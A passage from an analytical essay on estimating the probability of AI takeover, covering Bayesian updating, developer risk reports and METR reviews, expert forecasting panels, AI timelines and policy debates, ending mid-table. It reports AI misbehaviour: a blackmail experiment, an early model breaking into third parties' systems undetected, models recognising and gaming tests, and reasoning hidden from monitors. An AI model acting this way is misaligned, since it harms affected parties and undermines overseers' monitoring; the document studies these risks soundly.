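Two informed organisations can thus look at the same experiments and draw different lessons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this happens even when nobody is being stubborn. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is

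new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose everyone agrees that it is 2 for the 2026 incidents, meaning they were twice as likely if AI will eventually take over as if it won't. Someone who began at 10% moves from odds of 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%. Someone who began at 0.1% moves to about 0.2%. Each may feel that the other has ignored the evidence, even though both have doubled their odds.

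More evidence would eventually bring the two people's estimates together, but only if it were independent. Five independent findings, each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, would multiply the odds by 32. That would raise the first person's estimate to 78% and the second's to 3%, and ten such findings would raise them to 99% and 51%. But if the five findings all came from similar fictional scenarios by overlapping teams, they would probably share any flaw, and together they might justify little more than a single doubling of the odds. The criticism from Summerfield and colleagues therefore matters even to people who are already worried.

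In practice people also disagree about the likelihood ratio. One person might think the blackmail experiment had an 80% chance of producing its result if future AI will be dangerous and a 40% chance if it won't, so their odds of danger double. Another might think that any model trained on human fiction would complete the story with blackmail, and put the chance at 80% either way. Their ratio is 1, so given that belief they are right not to change their odds. Experiments with good controls can narrow this sort of disagreement by showing whether the fictional setting was responsible. They can do much less to resolve disagreement about the starting probabilities, which come from arguments, analogies and base rates that people already disagreed about.

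A bad incident might even lower someone's estimate of the probability of AI takeover. If they had expected the first serious misbehaviour to be a concealed attempt to seize power, recklessness that a company found and published might reassure them.

### What developers' risk reports add

Developers see far more of their models' behaviour than outsiders do, and some now publish structured arguments about what it implies. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models Anthropic had in July 2026 was low.

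As with Carlsmith's method, critics of the report can see which claim they dispute. But the report mostly states probabilities in words instead of numbers, which makes it hard to check how the claims combine. For example, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower arguments, two of which conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". If the four are independent, together they can reasonably support "very unlikely". But one rests on experience with earlier models and another on an assessment of the current ones, and both presumably assume that Anthropic would have noticed any serious misalignment. If that assumption is wrong, both arguments are weaker.

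METR has reviewed several of these documents. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. In a review of March 2026, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, and warned that some similar misbehaviour might have gone undetected. An early version of that model had in fact broken into third parties' systems in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. The harm was far from catastrophic, so the incident doesn't prove METR's judgment wrong, but METR made that judgment without knowing about it.

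METR published its review of the August report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the current risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

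The doubt about detection matters because the value of a clean test result depends on how often the tests catch dangerous models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers that probability to about 1% if the tests would catch 90% of dangerous models, but only to about 8% if they would catch 20%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting flaws in a model and seeing whether the tests find them, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

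The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Even then, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how it drew them from the evidence.

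In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge it for themselves. There is a good reason for secrecy when the evidence would help a competitor build more powerful AI, but the public then has to decide whose judgment to trust, much as with Hubinger's 10%.

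### From current models to more capable ones

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low may not hold for later systems, which could be more likely to succeed if they tried to take control. The risk of a takeover depends on both how likely a system is to attempt one and how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a current model would try to take control if it had the opportunity, and a one-in-a-million chance that it would succeed. The total risk is then one in five million. If a later model is no more inclined to try but has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the risk is 2%.

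Models' inclination to try may also change. Anthropic acknowledges as limitations of its report that capabilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. More capable models can also be harder to observe. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Methods that gave a fairly clear view of a model in 2025 may therefore reveal less about its successors, even if developers apply them just as carefully.

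Alarming findings about one model are as limited a guide to later models as reassuring ones. Mythos 5 was an outlier in Anthropic's tests, and a forecaster who extrapolated from earlier models through Mythos 5 would have expected the next ones to do worse, but they did better. Developers change their training from one model to the next, partly in response to the failures they find. A flaw in one generation is therefore some evidence that the next will have flaws, but not necessarily the same flaws or more serious ones.

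Judgments of present and future models can differ widely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said that, if he had to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human, he would probably pick Claude. But he remained very worried about future systems. He wrote this before the incidents of 2026, but the two judgments are consistent, because methods that work for current models may not work for future ones.

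The faster models improve, the sooner a finding of low risk goes out of date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

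## How uncertainty about AI progress changes the estimates

Any estimate of the probability of AI takeover depends on how capable AI becomes and when, on whether capable systems are misaligned, and on how well people respond. Carlsmith's six premises cover the same ground in finer steps. For a takeover by some given date, the estimate is roughly

P(takeover) = P(AI is capable enough) × P(it is misaligned, if capable) × P(people fail to stop it, if both)

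News about the pace of AI progress most directly affects the first factor, the probability that capable AI arrives in time, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who puts that probability at 40% would multiply their takeover estimate by 2.5 if they became certain of it, while someone already at 90% would raise theirs by only a ninth. But proof that AI progress had stalled for good would lower both estimates to nearly zero.

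The limit on increases also no longer applies if faster progress makes the other two factors worse, for instance by giving safety researchers and governments less time. To find out how much the speed of progress matters overall, we have to ask forecasters what they would expect at different speeds.

### Catastrophe in a slow world and a rapid one

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that began in June 2025 and will run through 2028 with largely the same participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts (computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

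In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Participants answered for two scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes similar scenarios. In its slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and handles half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In its rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

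The scenario figures below are the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The overall figures are from the same wave and appear in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI-caused catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
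| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Like the 2022 tournament's figures, these are not probabilities of takeover, since AI systems could take control without killing a tenth of humanity.

The figures for 2100 show what a change of mind about speed would do to an estimate. If the only possibilities are slow and rapid progress, then

overall risk = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

A person who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets a takeover probability of 2.5% + 1.5% = 4%, while a person who gives it a 75% chance gets 7.5% + 0.5% = 8%. They disagree strongly about how likely rapid progress is, but their estimates differ only by a factor of two.

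This calculation leaves out every speed between slow and rapid. It also treats the medians as one person's views, although the median expert for the slow scenario may not be the median expert for the rapid one. As a rough check, matching the overall figure of 5% by 2100 requires a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, while matching the figures for 2050 and 2030 requires 25% and about 24%. One consistent person's estimates would give the same chance each time, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 in all three cases. The mismatch is small enough for the formula to be a reasonable but imprecise guide.

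In 2025 the panel's experts estimated what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Their average answer was 23%. This earlier result doesn't confirm a chance of about 25%, because the experts were predicting the panel's responses, not the scenario's probability. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario should give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. The institute first reported the figure as a probability and corrected this after readers objected.

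In the table, the median expert also places nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2030, even if AI overtakes people at most tasks by then. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to get one attempt and lose soon after superintelligence arrives.

### How much of the disagreement is about speed?

Given the panel's figures for each scenario, the overall estimate must fall between 2% and 10%, whatever one believes about the speed of AI progress. Yet the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. We can't compare these levels directly with the panel's, because the panel considered a broader outcome, but the two sides answered the same question and their medians differed about 170-fold.

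Doubts about whether AI will overtake people at nearly all mental work by 2100 explain almost none of that gap, since both groups thought this about 90% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists four beliefs on which they did differ:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
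- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond

The first of these is still about capability. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. So the pace of progress up to 2030 may matter much less to this disagreement than how far AI eventually goes beyond human level, which forecasts for 2030 cannot establish.

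Nobody has measured how much each belief contributes to the gap between people's estimates, but fairly ordinary differences in beliefs can multiply into a very large gap. Suppose two people both give capable AI a 90% chance. One gives misalignment a 50% chance and a failed response a 45% chance, which makes that person's takeover estimate 20%. The other gives them 5% and 2.7%, which makes the estimate 0.12%. Misalignment accounts for a factor of 10 in the difference, the response for a factor of about 17, and capability for none of it.

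There is better evidence about AI's economic effects. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters how likely different speeds of AI progress were, and what would happen to the economy at each speed. Most of the disagreement came from beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Economic growth is a different question from takeover, but it would be surprising if experts agreed more about how advanced AI would affect human survival than about how it would affect GDP.

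Disagreement between experts is only part of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that it accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts about AI. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

AI models also give higher estimates of risk when they assume faster progress. For its dashboard, the institute asks four leading models for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, then asks again assuming that AI capabilities in six months are higher than expected (at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast). In September 2026, this assumption raised their estimates for 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the choice of model could change the estimate more than the assumption about capabilities did.

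Moving from the panel's slow world to its rapid one therefore seems to change the estimate by a factor of five for 2100 and about 12 for 2030. But different people's estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, usually called timelines, changed a great deal in 2026, though not for everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from LEAP's Wave 8, a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial AI system that can outperform a very good professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed.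 If that happened, the median date was 2050. A person who gave both median answers would see about a 40% chance by 2050.

The institute also asked again, nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% changed their answer by a point or less, 15% raised it by more, and 11% lowered it by more.

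The panel had reason to revise its estimates further before the survey closed. Participants forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

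Forecasts from the AI Futures Project moved much further. This small research group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

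The big change came in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

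All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress. At that point, a company would prefer a team made up only of its AI researchers to the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

These dates fall about two decades before the LEAP panel's median. Differences in definition can't explain the gap, because AI that beats top experts at virtually every task is, if anything, a more demanding milestone than the panel's AGI. But the panel answered six months before METR's study came out, and its next answers will show whether the same evidence changes a broader group's forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeating such panels may help to separate real changes in forecasters' views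 from noise.

### Responsive or unstable?

The November revision is a good example of responding to evidence in two respects. A forecaster who gives something a 4% chance and then sees it happen should change their mind. The AI Futures Project had also published its expectations in advance, so readers can see how big the surprise was and what caused it.

The surprise could also mean that the measurement is inaccurate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI is responsible for 80% of it in the same sense as before, AI's own contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. One of the project's calculations assumes that the contribution was already 1.2 in May, so the low end would mean no increase since May. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Even Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR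 but not on this study, relied on the public version when she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The project's dates also depend on the method. Extending recent trends in different ways gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. The project's main model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date when those runs must also match the estimate for May. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the model had been wrong "highly preliminary". These results are not independent confirmation, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic and many of the people who revised their timelines in November were reacting to the same METR study.

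In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who revised their estimates should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing how fast they were moving. He also worries that some are now going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. His own probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%.

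One way to check for the first problem is to look at the direction of past revisions, which should be unpredictable if forecasters use all the evidence they have. All three of the project's timeline updates described here moved towards earlier dates. This is only weak evidence that the project had been reacting too slowly, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if earlier and later were equally likely each time. The record of forecasters in general is stronger evidence. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most of them expected slower progress over the past 18 months than occurred.

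### Did estimates of the danger move as well?

How much a new forecast of AI progress changes the probability of takeover depends on the deadline. Someone might think there is a 20% chance of takeover within ten years of AI surpassing top experts, whenever that happens, and almost none before or after. If they move the expected arrival of such AI from 2040 to 2028, their probability of takeover by 2038 rises from almost zero to 20%, but their probability by 2100 stays at 20%. The earlier date would raise their overall probability only if faster progress made takeover more likely or if they had previously doubted that such AI would arrive at all.

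Judging by the panel's figures, faster AI progress increases the risk of catastrophe, but only by a limited amount. If the median expert became certain of rapid progress by 2030, their estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 5% to 10%.

The median expert estimate of an AI catastrophe was lower in 2026 than in 2022, even though AI had improved much faster in between than either experts or superforecasters had expected. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. In 2026, the median LEAP expert gave 5% for almost the same outcome. LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, so the lower figure may reflect a different group of people rather than a change of mind. Still, four years of rapid progress haven't produced a rising expert consensus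 on catastrophe.

Paul Christiano's warnings have become more urgent, but readers can easily mistake the dates in them for probabilities. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months and wants companies to pause. Christiano's published estimate of the probability of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year is 4%. That risk may well justify a pause, but it also means he thinks there is a 96% chance that no such loss of control will occur in that time.

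### Less time to learn

Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations for Wave 9 that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. It also leaves less time to find out whether the danger is real. If each year of testing had a 30% chance of exposing a dangerous tendency in AI systems, the chance of exposing it would be 97% within ten years but 66% within three.

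AI can make up for some of the lost time by speeding up safety research, so researchers might run as many experiments in 2027 as they did in several earlier years. Other kinds of evidence are harder to speed up. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration said they would be reassured if AI progressed for years without systems becoming able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Very fast progress would leave too little time for that. Most of that study's questions resolve in 2030, as does the next large group from the 2022 tournament. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI may surpass top experts two years or more before anyone can use those questions to see which forecasters deserved trust.

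Warnings could also come too late. Some Wave 9 forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, but only a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these figures imply about a 16% chance of a warning on that scale by 2031.

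### The argument that society changes slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI progress behind most of these worries. They argue that AI methods improve faster than developers can turn them into useful products, and that people and organisations adopt those products more slowly still. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until decades later, when they redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades too, with adoption slowest where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, an impressive new model gives AI systems little power by itself, and people have time to notice problems and fix them.

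Many economists share part of this outlook. In Karger and colleagues' study, the average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet most forecast economic growth close to past trends, citing delays in adoption among other reasons. Even in the rapid-progress scenario, they expected growth of about 3.5% a year, a rate the United States has seen before.

This is a strong argument against a takeover that happens gradually, as businesses and governments hand more decisions to AI. It is weaker against one that starts inside an AI company. AI developers are among the fastest adopters of their own technology, and a system that runs much of their research wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to change how they work. To stay in power, though, the system would need electricity, chips and machines, which humans would control at first. Slow progress in robotics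 would make staying in power harder.

Slow institutions can also both reduce and increase the danger, because a government that takes ten years to hand important decisions to AI may take just as long to pass a safety law. The panel's median expert gave only a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count towards the forecast, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it showed that a government can act quickly against particular AI models.

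## Using a probability that rests on weak evidence

Governments have begun to restrict AI models even though nobody can yet measure the risk of a takeover. Some people think officials should ignore the available probability estimates, while others think officials can't avoid relying on such estimates, whether or not they write them down.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Besides doubting how forecasters arrive at their estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts people owes them an explanation. Their example is a rule against releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The rule would burden some people and companies far more than others, and a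 government that cited only a 3% risk estimate would not be giving them a reason they could examine and dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think such forecasts may be helpful for private decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers make anyone's meaning clearer. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think that is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

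A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, replied that people who recommend policies always have some estimate in mind, and that leaving out the number only hides it. For instance, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they don't say by how much. Numbers also make it easier to see when a judgment changes. In January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", which could mean almost any probability. The combined Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

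The reply also shows, by accident, how using numbers makes mistakes easier to notice. In its example, someone puts the probability of extinction by AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of raising it that far already implies a risk of at least ten in a million today, ten times the original estimate. If the example had used "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" instead of numbers, nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

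This is a good argument for stating estimates, but it doesn't meet the demand for reasons. A minister who announces a 3% risk has stated a judgment without justifying it and, unlike with Ukraine, the outcome won't come in time to show whether the judgment was sound. The product manager also conceded, in a comment under the reply, that single numbers are a poor way to describe someone's model of the world.

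### Who has to prove their case?

Several readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can know that the risk is high, nobody can know that it is low either. One reader imagined that humanity had received a reliable message that aliens would arrive in 20 years. We would have no past cases or theory to calculate the risk from, but few people would conclude that governments should do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor had used aliens to make the opposite point, that nobody should take an 80% chance of a landing seriously without evidence. Only the reader's example includes a good reason to think aliens are coming. AI companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, but people still dispute whether they will succeed and whether the result would be hostile.

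Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a note that people who want the government to restrict others have to justify their high estimates, while people who oppose restrictions don't have to prove that the risk is low. That is a reasonable rule for coercion, but it doesn't cover their own claim that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. That claim also needs evidence, and they leave it for a later essay.

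In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk. Emergency rooms check many patients for heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. In January 1986, engineers argued for hours that cold weather made it too dangerous to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers overruled them, and the seven crew members died. The engineers had no large trials from which to calculate a failure rate, so they relied on rough judgment. Price argues that decision-makers often have to work with such judgments because doing nothing is also a choice.

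The *Challenger* comparison is too favorable to the people who warn about AI, as Price partly acknowledges, because the engineers had designed the parts they were worried about, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. But the two rules conflict less than they seem to. Price sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, for example by listening to experts and paying for research, which restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor set a high bar for limiting what people may do. The rules conflict only over measures that are costly and coercive but might prevent a catastrophe, such as a pause in AI development.

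### Acting before the evidence is clear

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report adds that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. More than 100 experts contributed, including Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser, but the report doesn't necessarily represent any one contributor's views. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

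A United Nations scientific panel described the same problem in July, warning that governments need scientific evidence but may get it only after their chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is hardly independent confirmation, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first group and co-chairs the UN panel. But few people dispute the point. Narayanan and Kapoor concede it in their essay, but add that governments still have to set priorities among risks, and give alien invasion as an example of one that governments don't worry much about.

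Geoffrey Irving, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the dilemma calls for a pause now. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He writes that he is "not claiming precision", and uses the number to convey that several of the most fundamental debates about AI are unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he concludes that people have to act despite the uncertainty.

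Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Companies deliberately train for abilities close to these. His case also concerns whether good behaviour will carry over to much more capable systems. In an August interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When his team trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. He thinks the leading companies' methods could work for superintelligence, but that all the evidence for them comes from weaker systems.

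Unresolved debates don't necessarily imply a probability of 50%. Suppose we have no idea who is right in three independent debates, so we give each side even odds. If the pessimists must be right in all three for everyone to die, the risk is 12.5%. If being right in one is enough, it is 87.5%. Irving's figure therefore depends on a judgment about how the debates fit together, and a reader who doesn't share that judgment has no reason to adopt the figure. Irving could reply that a pause would be worthwhile even at 12.5%.

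That reply still leaves open what a pause would achieve, which is the weakest point in his argument. If we know too little to say how likely a catastrophe is, we may also know too little to say whether a pause would make it less likely. A pause that bound only the careful companies could let careless ones catch up. A pause might also end with the same debates unresolved, if the only way to settle them is to build a superintelligence and see what it does.

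Irving gave 80,000 Hours some reasons to think a pause would help. He said that safer training methods may turn out to be slower, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that companies in the middle of a race can't accept that delay. Researchers could also use the time to study superintelligence through mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce the problems they expect. But he also said that no current method for having AI systems supervise themselves definitely works at scale, and that he had no settled view on what a pause should restrict. He accepted that a pause would have economic costs, since stronger models would do more things better and more cheaply, though he expects enormous growth from existing models alone. Someone deciding on a pause has to weigh those costs against its likely effect, which the 50% figure doesn't measure.

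### Randomness and ignorance

Irving uses a probability to express how little people know, but probabilities are bad at expressing that. Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes reporting two other numbers alongside the probability. Lohn first distinguishes randomness from ignorance. When we roll a die, not knowing which face will come up is randomness, while not knowing what is on the faces is ignorance.

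In Lohn's example, a die has six faces and we have seen only three. One has a star and two are blank. We can then give three different answers about the next roll:

- We know of one star among the six faces, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this the Belief.
- One of the three faces we have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3. This assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones.
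- Two faces are certainly blank, but the other four could all have stars. Lohn calls this 4/6 the Plausibility.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists only because three faces are hidden. If we saw all six, the three numbers would be the same, and the only uncertainty left would be how the die lands.

For AI, Lohn suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, or everything except the certainty that it won't happen. To get a probability, Lohn ignores the ignorance and calculates C/(C + N). Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

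| [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Suppose two experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. The first thinks we know all we need to know to set that probability, as we do with a fair four-sided die. The second has almost no evidence either way, and the little there is leans three to one against catastrophe. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell these two experts apart.

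The second expert's 25% also depends on leaving out their ignorance. Dividing that ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe instead gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. This is close to Irving's figure, and it comes from nearly complete ignorance. Converting such a view into a single probability requires a rule for the missing evidence, and here the second rule gives twice the probability of the first.

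Lohn applies the idea to the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, whose probabilities were 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.0005, if the sceptics' numbers were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, though, and Lohn thinks the reasons they gave make it more likely that their Beliefs differed too.

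### Combining two experts

The mathematics behind Belief and Plausibility, known as Dempster–Shafer theory, can also combine several people's views. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another 20%. We first have to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If both experts are certain about everything except chance, their views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the calculation goes as follows:

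1. Multiply the parts where they agree. For catastrophe this gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and for no catastrophe 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
2. Multiply the parts where they contradict each other and add the results. This gives 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29, which is the conflict.
3. Decide what to do with the conflict. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest, dividing by 0.71, to give [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, to give [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

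With Dempster's rule, Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. With Yager's, Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Lohn also works out what happens if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% are pure ignorance, and what happens if an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the rest as ignorance:

| What the experts' answers mean | Dempster: Belief / Plausibility | Yager: Belief / Plausibility |
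|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042 / 0.042 | 0.03 / 0.32 |
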